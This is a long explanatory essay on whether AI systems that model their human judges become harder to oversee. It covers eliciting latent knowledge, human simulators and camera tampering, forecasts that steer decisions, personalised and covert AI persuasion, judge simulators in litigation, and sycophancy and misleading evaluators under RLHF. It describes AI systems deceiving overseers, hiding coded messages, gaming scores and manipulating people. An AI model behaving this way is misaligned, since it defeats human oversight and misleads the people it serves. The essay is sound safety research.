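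Even a perfect prediction of Ana's verdict would reproduce her mistakes. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that when a system models its judges, their approval also becomes less informative.

They imagine using an advanced AI system to design a new city's mass transit. Engineers first test it on made-up cities. Its designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about its reviewers, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has learned what reviewers approve of, some of the design's appeal may come from catering to them. Their approval is then weaker evidence that the design is good, even if they review it as carefully as before.

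Bayes' rule shows how much weaker it could be:

chance that an approved proposal is good = (share good × approval rate for good ones) ÷ (share of all proposals approved)

Suppose half of 100 proposals are good and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. What matters is how many bad ones they also approve:

| Bad proposals that pass review | Good ones approved | Bad ones approved | Chance that an approved proposal is good |
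|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 | 10 | 45/55 = 82% |
| 80%, after selection for approval | 45 | 40 | 45/85 = 53% |

After selection, an approved proposal is only slightly more likely to be good than the 50% you would have assumed without any review. The developer might not notice, because reviewers now approve 85 proposals instead of 55, which looks like progress. The system may also have become better at designing transit, but the share of good proposals would have to rise from 50% to 80% to bring the last column back to 82%.

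Kumar and Garrabrant compare optimising a system for a predicted verdict to studying past exams instead of the subject. As a student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of what they know.

Keeping knowledge of people out of the system doesn't fully solve the problem. When reviewers reject a design, engineers will adjust the system and try again, which also favours designs that get past reviewers. If a bad design has a 20% chance of passing each review and the adjustments never fix the real fault, the design has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its reviewers, because such a system can constantly test ideas on its model.

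They also worry about bugs, since a system that can predict what people value can do more damage if a mistake reverses its goal. OpenAI reported a small example in 2019, when a bug flipped the sign of the reward while researchers were fine-tuning its model GPT-2. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

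### Can people oversee a system that knows nothing about them?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that losing an independent check adds risk, but he thought it mattered far less than building the system well. The arithmetic supports him if the system is good. When 95% of its proposals are good, an approved one has a 96% chance of being good even if reviewers pass 80% of the bad ones. But developers rely on the reviews to find out whether the system is good, so they can't assume the 95%.

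Shah also doubted that the check was ever fully independent. A transit design that suits people reflects what they want, so any system that can produce one must know something about them. He expected the most useful systems to know a great deal about people, and thought developers would be unlikely to give that up without strong global coordination or one developer far ahead of the rest.

In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, with a marketing system needing to learn a lot and a physics system little. Garrabrant replied that a system also learns about people when they give feedback on its reasoning as well as its results. Shah agreed but still wanted the feedback, because he thought it made safe behaviour more likely. Since human oversight requires a system to know something about people, a ban on such knowledge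 would rule out much of that oversight.

By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding models of people had changed. If a system is only meant to reason about physics, an inspector might be able to notice when it starts reasoning about people. It would be much harder to tell honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning. He wasn't sure which approach was safer overall and wanted researchers to work on both.

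For chatbots, it is mostly too late to choose, because they learn from text that people wrote. But developers can still set aside some judges and never train on their verdicts or select outputs by predicting them. Those judges' approval at the end will then be better evidence. This protects against a system that has learned one panel's quirks, but not one that has learned to exploit mistakes almost everyone makes.

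### Reporting what a person would believe

Another approach is to ask the system to report the information it has. An AI that has replaced a diamond with a fake presumably has some internal record of the swap, even if nobody watching could tell. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, explains why it is hard to train a system to report such information.

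"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others tamper with the camera so that the diamond only appears safe.

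To catch the tampering, developers could train a "reporter", an addition to the prediction model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, so they have to hope that it will answer honestly in the others. Training could instead produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

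| Case | What a person would conclude | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond is safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Training: a clumsy thief takes it on camera | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Later: a thief takes it and fakes the video | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so they get the same score and the training data doesn't favour the honest one. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

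A human simulator is the right tool for predicting Ana's verdicts, including her errors. It is dangerous when people mistake its predictions for the system's own knowledge.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into mathematical proofs. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a system can learn, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a method that judges systems only by their behaviour still cannot guarantee an honest one.

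The second result doesn't imply that an honest system is unlikely. Real training is more likely to produce some solutions than others that behave identically, perhaps because they are simpler, and developers can inspect a model's internals as well as its answers. The proofs don't rule out that both could help.

### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas by having one side propose a training method and the other invent a case in which it would fail. In early 2022, their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) reports that it received 197 proposals. The organisation awarded $274,000, but many of the proposals resembled ideas it had already considered. The first three remedies below come from the original report and the last two from the contest.

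| Remedy | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person plan the tampering and label the result | The planner knows things that an observer would miss | The reporter simulates a better-informed person |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Simulating a person requires a model of all that person's beliefs | Translating the AI's knowledge into human terms may be even more complicated |
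| Penalise slow reporters | An honest reporter can reuse what the AI has already worked out | Translating that knowledge may take longer than simulating a person |
| Penalise reporters that help predict what people believe | A human simulator contains a model of people | Training finds a scrambled simulator that is useless for anything else |
| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | True answers contain useful information | The reporter hides coded messages in false answers |

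These failures are possible, but nobody has shown that they would happen in practice. The Alignment Research Center rejects a method if its researchers can imagine a plausible model that defeats it, because they worry that methods that work on today's AI could suddenly stop working on more capable systems. A method that fails this test can still be worth using.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest using the prediction model without letting it choose actions. They agree that always picking the action with the happiest predicted video could lead to a world where people only look happy. But developers could ask the model for other predictions, such as what a researcher who starts a project today will have found in a year. One danger is that the model might predict text that another AI wrote without anyone realising.

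### Recent experiments

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a model how unreliable its evaluator was. A small Qwen model saw one-digit sums with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility, which was given by a label in the prompt. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, a level the model had never seen.

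The model trained with labels agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without them. Randomly shuffled labels didn't help, so the benefit came from what the labels meant. But three of the nine training runs didn't reduce the problem.

The task was also easier than it sounds, because the model only had to continue a pattern it had seen in training. Whenever agreeing earned less than 1 point, the model scored higher by pointing out the mistake, so the lower half of the training range already rewarded honesty. Developers would also need to know how unreliable each evaluator is, which is difficult when nobody can check the answers.

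Other methods try to avoid using human judgments on the hard cases. Some look for a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates statements from their opposites, hoping the pattern represents truth. Others train on easy questions and hope the result carries over to hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of these methods on data where something other than truth stood out (*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026).

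In one test, a Llama model compared a right and a wrong solution to a school maths problem. The methods were less accurate when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. In another test, the task was to sort political statements by factual accuracy, but most methods sorted them by political leaning. Combining methods only partly helped. These results are worrying because what people believe is likely to stand out in a model trained on human writing, so a method meant to find truth could easily find human belief instead.

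*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows a related limit in a method that looks for labels that fit together well according to the model. The researchers invented a person who always prefers poems that mention the sun, then used the method to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing. Without examples of a person's choices, such a method can only bring out ideas the model already connects with the task. It might bring out what a model has learned about a summary's accuracy, but it won't reveal that Ana dislikes long sentences.

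### Predictions that change the judge

So far, the judge has reached her verdict without hearing the prediction. If Ana does hear it, the prediction may affect what she decides.

Researchers often grade forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief. The Brier score, the average squared error, is one example. But this guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. An honest forecast of probability p has this expected score, where lower is better:

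expected Brier score = p × (1 − p)

Suppose Ana is undecided about a summary. If she hears that she has a 50% chance of approving it, she stays undecided, and the forecast is correct. If she hears 90%, she reads the summary more generously and approves it 90% of the time, so that forecast is correct too. But the expected squared error is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.09 for the 90% forecast, so the scoring rule rewards the predictor for making Ana easier to predict.

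*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which this kills people. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

| Predicted risk | Extra care? | Real risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
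| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

A predictor that cares only about its score will say exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care and will probably die.

The hospital could ask for two forecasts of the risk, which would honestly be 20% with extra care and 90% without it. If the predictor reports these, the hospital provides the care and the predictor expects a score of 0.16. If it falsely claims that the risk with care is 95%, the hospital withholds the care and the predictor expects a better score, 0.09, on its forecast without care. The false claim is never scored, because nobody finds out what would have happened with extra care.

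Hudson's solution is to have two predictors compete:

predictor's result = rival's Brier score − its own Brier score

If both predictors are honest, each expects a result of zero whatever the hospital does, so neither gains by steering the decision. If one instead claims that the risk with care is 95%, the other can truthfully say 20%. The hospital acts on the more hopeful forecast for each option, so the patient gets the care and the honest predictor wins by about 0.56.

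The main proof assumes that both predictors know the real probabilities. If they share a false belief, competition won't correct it. Hudson's experiments also had only eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Competition kept forecasts accurate across all the actions. Without competition, the model became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, because it was influencing the choice.

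Training on stored verdicts doesn't directly reward a model for influencing the judges, because they decided before the forecasts existed. The problem could arise if a model searches for the forecast that will score best, if developers show Ana several models' forecasts and keep the model that predicts her most accurately, or if a version of market making shows her the predictor's own estimates.

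*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes training a system only to explain a fixed set of data, so no goal about the effects of its answers should shape its predictions.

Even a disinterested forecast can influence Ana, because she may defer to it, as some people may have done with the AI agent that helped them plan their medical care. To test for this, a developer could take a random sample of cases, record her verdict in each before she sees the forecast, and check whether she agrees with forecasts more often when she sees them first.

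## Does knowing the person make a model more persuasive?

Someone who wants to change Ana's mind could use a model that simulates her to decide what to tell her. The model would have to predict her current view, predict how an argument would change it, and write the argument that would change it most. It could predict her current view perfectly and still be unable to predict which arguments would change it.

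Suppose a campaign wants support for a new tram line. It can argue that trams save money or that they reduce pollution. These invented figures show three people's support out of 100 and how far each argument would raise it:

| Person | Support now | Shift from money argument | Shift from pollution argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | +6 | +4 |
| Ben | 50 | +7 | +5 |
| Carla | 80 | +3 | +5 |

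Knowing everyone's current support doesn't help the campaign choose. Ana and Ben are 30 points apart, yet the money argument works better on both. If everyone hears it, support rises by 5.3 points on average. If Carla hears the pollution argument instead, the average rises to 6.0:

gain from tailoring = average of each person's largest shift − largest average shift from a single argument

The campaign gains 0.7 points here only if it knows that Carla is the exception. If the same argument works best on nearly everyone, even very good profiles add little.

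Models seem bad at spotting the exceptions. In the survey experiments described earlier, GPT-4 was much better at predicting a message's average effect than at predicting which groups the message would affect. *Digital twins* have also missed changes in people's choices. In one of the Columbia studies in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people showed the "attraction effect", in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar, better one more popular. The digital twins did not show it, and they predicted less than 60% of individual choices.

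*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) uses a person's past writing to predict whether an argument will change their mind. Its data come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and say which replies changed it. The paper argues that methods for imitating a user tend to pick up their style and usual topics but miss their values, which matter more for persuading them.

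### GPT-4 with and without a profile

In the best-known experiment on personalised persuasion, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025) randomly assigned 900 people to debate either GPT-4 or another person online about questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after a debate of about ten minutes.

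The researchers compared the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterwards. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Opponent | Odds compared with a human who had no profile | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

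The 81.2% compares GPT-4 with a profile to a human without one, so it combines the benefit of personalisation with any advantage GPT-4 has over people. Comparing GPT-4 with and without a profile isolates that benefit. The odds were 1.812/1.219, or about 1.49, times as high with the profile.

Because of a calculation error, the original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the difference as 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a p-value of 0.07. They now say this comparison cannot establish that personalisation helped.

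The interval is so wide because only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. The estimate implies that when the two versions differ in persuasiveness, the personalised one is more persuasive about 60% of the time, but the data are consistent with anything from 49% to 69%. The experiment is decent evidence that GPT-4 with a profile is more persuasive than an ordinary human debater, but it provides only weak evidence about the profile's effect.

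### A much larger test

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had enough participants to detect a small effect. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In a typical condition, their ratings moved 9.4 points towards the model's side.

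The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They put each participant's initial rating and reasons in the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included such information, or used a personalised reward model. The second and third methods also used nine demographic and political facts about each participant.

| Change to the model or prompt | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
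| Personalisation, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, open models | 2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

Personalisation helped (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64 points), but no method in any of the experiments gained more than one point.

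The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average gain for leading commercial models was only 0.63 points. Most of the benefit came from predicting what persuades people in general.

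People in general are persuaded by a lot of information, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. But the models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

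*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different result on the role of information. In its two experiments with seven leading models, calls to action were strongly associated with larger shifts in opinion, but explicit sources and numbers were not. These results do not establish causation.

### Why do the estimates differ?

The two estimates of personalisation's effect are less contradictory than they look. If people's ratings of an issue typically vary by 15 to 30 points, a gain of 0.43 points raises the odds of greater agreement by roughly 3 to 5%. That is far below the 49% that Salvi and colleagues estimated, but it is inside their corrected confidence interval. So the large study could be right about the size of the effect, and the small one could have overestimated it by chance.

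The designs may also have made profiles more useful in the debates. Salvi's team told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't present many facts, and choosing what to say may have mattered more. In an ordinary conversation, people reveal what they think, and a model without a profile can respond to that. Participants in these debates had to defend a randomly assigned side, so their arguments may have revealed little about their real views, and the profile may have been the best evidence of them.

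Other experiments have given mixed results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages GPT-4 tailored to personal attributes were no more persuasive than its generic ones. They suggested that the strongest argument for a policy may not depend on the audience, or that GPT-4 may misjudge what narrow demographic groups believe. The second explanation fits the survey results, in which demographics helped models very little in predicting individuals' answers. But in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stressed that they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and expected later experiments to find some benefit.

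*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that researchers should ask which kinds of profile help and by how much, rather than whether personalisation can help at all. In principle, a model that has a profile should never do worse than one without, because it can always ignore the profile and send the generic message.

In practice, models do use profiles, and a wrong one can backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), appeals for donations that the model had tailored to the wrong sort of person raised less than generic appeals in both studies. Correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one. Write q for the chance that the profile is right, g for the gain when it is, and l for the loss when it is wrong:

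expected gain = q × g − (1 − q) × l

If a mismatch reduces persuasion twice as much as a match increases it, the profile has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to be worth using. Accurate predictions of the person therefore help persuasion partly by preventing mismatches.

How researchers measure success also matters. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), models did clearly better when they had access to the client's full profile, but another model scored those dialogues, and it may reward an argument for matching the profile whether or not it would convince anyone. People's impressions of a chatbot can also be a poor guide to whether it changes what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how much they gave to charity.

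### Eight weeks with a familiar chatbot

A commercial chatbot may have far more information about a user than her age and party. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that ChatGPT and Claude let users describe their interests and values, and also store memories about them. These chatbots can influence a user over months of conversation, and she may come to trust them.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closest to testing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used AI could ask their usual assistant to write a document about them for the new chatbot. Everyone used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began.

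For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was supposed to raise the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation. Other participants had the ordinary version throughout, and some of them then had one conversation with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their view.

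| Treatment | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was so small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants had seen a mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, it shifted the others by about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034/0.6), which is still tiny, so passing remarks seem to have little cumulative effect.

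The comparison favours the open conversation in one way, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In the large UK study, 36 to 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later. If the same share lasted here, the open conversation would still have about four times the effect of the covert campaign.

The experiment did not compare a personalised chatbot with an impersonal one, so it doesn't show how much the personal information added. It does show that familiarity and a profile are a poor substitute for an argument. When participants were paid to discuss social media with the same familiar chatbot, instructing the chatbot to be positive about social media shifted their views by 0.168 standard deviations. A company with a more captive audience, or a subject that comes up every day, might shift views by more than 0.034.

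Newer models are more persuasive than most people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, but the models still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

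The models' advantage over debaters came mostly from how much they wrote. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. This is better evidence that information matters than the earlier correlations are, because the researchers directly changed how much a model could write. The unrestricted models also beat people across almost every demographic and political group tested, so a campaign can apparently get most of the benefit without knowing who it is talking to.

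### Preparing for nine particular judges

The experiments above test persuasion on members of the public, and the model usually knows little about them. Lawyers at the US Supreme Court, by contrast, try to persuade nine justices whose questions and opinions are available in decades of public records.

In November 2025, the lawyer Neal Katyal argued *Learning Resources v. Trump* before the Supreme Court, in which a group of businesses challenged President Trump's tariffs. The Court ruled for the businesses 6–3 in February 2026. In a TED talk that May, Katyal said he had prepared with a custom AI trained on every question the justices had asked in 25 years and everything they had written. The legal AI company Harvey says it built the system, Harvey Moot, with his team.

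Katyal said the system predicted some of the justices' questions "almost verbatim". According to Law360's *Shhh, What AI?*, his examples were Gorsuch's question about the power to tax, Kavanaugh's about the difference between tariffs and embargoes, and Barrett's about refunds. He also credited the system with finding an "escape route" that would let Chief Justice Roberts side with him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* (2026).

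This is Katyal's own account of a case he won, and a few striking matches are weak evidence. Any good lawyer would expect questions about taxation and refunds in a case about tariffs. A system that generates hundreds of questions will also get some nearly right. To know how well it did, we would need its full list, the real questions it missed, and a list that experienced lawyers drew up without it.

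An independent test of other simulators had less encouraging results. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Facts & Fictions*, gave models the facts of a case and the hearing transcript up to a point, then asked what a particular justice would say next. Most models covered more than 60% of the legal issues that the real justices raised, but when the researchers compared the details, no model covered more than 41%. The simulated justices almost never asked hypothetical questions, which real justices often use to test where a lawyer's argument would lead.

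The simulators were also too polite. The best ones objected less than 40% of the time when a lawyer broke courtroom decorum, and models detected a lawyer's switch to the opponent's side mid-argument less than 10% of the time. A lawyer who practised only with them might come to expect such mistakes to go unchallenged.

Even perfect predictions of the questions would not show that the AI changed a vote, because nobody can rerun the hearing without it. If Roberts alone had voted the other way, Katyal's side would still have won 5–4. Mitu Gulati, a law professor who studies the Court, told Bloomberg Law that he found it hard to imagine that oral argument had changed anybody's vote. The system probably helped Katyal prepare better answers, which is useful but much less than the talk implied.

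### When does preparing become exploiting?

In April 2026, Justice Sonia Sotomayor told law students that a colleague had mentioned a computer system with a high success rate at predicting the Court's decisions. She called this a very bad thing because "it shows we're way too predictable", as Fischer (2026) reports in *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns*.

Gulati takes the opposite view. He finds it reassuring if an AI can detect patterns in the justices' reasoning, because that suggests they aren't just picking the result they want. Which view is right depends on the pattern. A justice who always follows the text of a law is predictable in a way that helps people obey it, but a justice can also be predictable because she always sides with her party. Ideology may account for much of the accuracy of today's court predictions.

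Lawyers have long studied judges, and it is generally considered fair to bring a textual argument to a judge who cares about text. But Daniel Epps, a law professor who once clerked at the Supreme Court, thought Katyal had crossed a line by talking as though he could manipulate the justices into changing their votes.

A useful test is whether the argument would still work if the judge knew why the lawyer had chosen it. Suppose a system correctly predicts that Ana, the editor, will check every date, and a writer corrects the dates for that reason. She would be glad to know why he did it. If the system correctly predicts that she will skim the last page, and another writer puts a doubtful claim there, he is exploiting her because he relies on her failing to do her job.

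The same test applies in court. Federal judges in the war crimes experiment tended to favour the remorseful defendant. A lawyer who used a simulation to find which legally irrelevant details moved a particular judge would be exploiting a weakness, even if each detail were true. The test won't settle every case, however, because lawyers already choose sympathetic clients for major lawsuits and judges know they do this.

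AI makes this kind of search much easier. A lawyer could try 10,000 versions of an argument on a simulated Barrett and keep the one with the highest predicted chance of success. With simulations as inaccurate as today's, the winning version would often exploit a quirk of the simulation and fail to persuade the real Barrett. As simulations improve, more of the weaknesses that the search finds will be ones Barrett actually has.

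In an ordinary lawsuit, the other side can point out a bad argument and use the same tools, but the judges may not be able to use them. Fischer reports Barrett saying that the Court doesn't use AI because it would be insecure. TaxProf Blog's *the ai arms race in supreme court litigation may be asymmetric* (2026) contrasts Katyal's preparation with the Court's reputation for technophobia and Justice Thomas's remark about AI, "I don't even know what that is." But cheap simulators could also reduce an existing inequality. Zhang and colleagues note that wealthy firms already hire former judges for practice hearings. Lawyers with less money could get some of that help from a model.

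### Making judges harder to predict

France has gone furthest in restricting predictions about individual judges. Article 33 of its March 2019 justice reform law bans reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks "with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting" their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiling judges could lead to pressure on them or to litigants seeking out a favourable court.

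The law forbids using a judge's identity to predict a case, but allows predictions from the facts. By restricting comparisons between judges, it also makes it harder for the public to discover that some treat similar families differently. Zambrano could still study this in child custody cases by replacing the judges' names with pseudonyms, but a parent cannot use the results to find out how her own judge tends to rule. The ban is also hard to enforce against a law firm that builds a model privately and never mentions it.

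Stiglitz prefers to limit the information that courts release. He proposes three levers, each of which some courts already use for other reasons:

| What the court controls | Existing practice | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|
| When it names the judges on a case | From about two months before the hearing to the same morning | Lawyers have less time to tailor their case |
| Whether judges sign opinions | Signed individually, or issued in the name of the court | Models have less writing by each judge to learn from |
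| Whether it publishes dissents | The EU's Court of Justice publishes none | Models cannot see how individuals voted |

Changing when a court names the judges is easy, but it does nothing at the Supreme Court, where all nine justices normally hear every case. Unsigned opinions and secret dissents would help there, but they would hide from the public how each justice uses her power, and they might change the decisions themselves. A model could also go on predicting the current justices for years from their existing record.

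Stiglitz sees value in predictable judges, because people need to know what the law requires and can settle disputes more cheaply when they agree about who would win. But he worries that lawyers will stop bringing cases that models predict they will lose. Before *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in schools, even Thurgood Marshall, who argued it, doubted that he had a majority of the justices. A model trained on earlier decisions would probably have predicted a loss and given him reason to give up. Similarly, a model trained on a judge's record may steer lawyers away from the new argument that would have persuaded her.

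Judges might also defer to the forecasts. Roberts has worried that it could take "a great deal of courage" to rule against an algorithm's confident prediction. Withholding data from lawyers wouldn't do much to prevent this deference if judges read the predictions too.

### Rules on profiling voters and customers

The most direct rules on using personal data to persuade people are European. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has let online political advertisers use personal data to target people only if those people supplied the data and explicitly agreed to that use. It also bans profiling based on sensitive data, including ethnicity and political opinions, both of which were in the profiles that Salvi's team gave GPT-4. Under the EU's general data protection law, anyone can make a company stop profiling them for direct marketing.

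These rules fit advertisements better than conversations, and it is much less clear that they cover a chatbot that slips its owner's opinion into advice about household budgets, as in Velez and colleagues' experiment. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty, but only where they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A slight shift in someone's view of basic income would probably not qualify.

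There are good privacy reasons to restrict profiling, regardless of its effect on persuasion. But a campaign that followed all these rules could still use a model with no information about its audience to overwhelm each person with plausible claims, some of them false. Present evidence suggests that doing without profiling would reduce the campaign's persuasive effect by less than half a point out of nine.

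## Do models trained on human approval learn to exploit particular judges?

A chatbot can learn to take advantage of people even when nobody intends it, because developers train it on people's approval. If raters like replies that agree with them, training makes agreement more common, whether or not the raters are right. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

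Most raters share some weaknesses. Almost anyone who has only three minutes to check a long answer will miss errors, so a model can win approval for wrong answers without knowing who will read them. Other weaknesses belong to one person or group. If one editor skims the last page and others don't, a model can exploit this only if it has some clue that she is the judge. There is good evidence that models can learn to exploit shared weaknesses through training. For individual ones, the main evidence comes from simulated users.

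### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training magnifies a bias in raters' choices. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model initially agrees with it 20% of the time. When raters compare a reply that agrees with one that corrects the mistake, they pick the agreeing one 62% of the time. A standard reward model will then score agreement about 0.5 higher than correction. If all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies get another, training has this effect:

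odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(training strength × score difference)

Training strength is how hard training pushes the model towards high scores, as opposed to keeping it close to its original behaviour.

| Training strength | Share of replies that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 10 | 97% |

Training on raters' 62% preference for agreement can produce a model that agrees almost every time. If the raters had preferred corrections, the same training would have made agreement rarer.

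Shapira and colleagues collected factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

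Raters' preference for agreement also depends on who they are and what they are rating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference in three public datasets. The reply that raters preferred was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries. Much of this preference is harmless, because users are often right.

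The datasets differ more on mistaken claims about morality and relationships. Chatbot Arena's raters preferred agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's leaned against it by 2.3 points. The datasets also contain different conversations, and their raters received different instructions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the raters themselves.

Replacing human raters with an AI grader doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". They trained a small Llama model separately on each set of instructions. On average, these models agreed when they shouldn't have in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained on instructions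 that favoured the opposite values. The effect was small, even though the researchers had picked values likely to cause it. With 20 values picked at random, the effects went in both directions.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They trained small models on two tasks, then paid people to check the models' work, with bonuses for accuracy. In the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, given the model's argument for one of them. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

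| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, preferences from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
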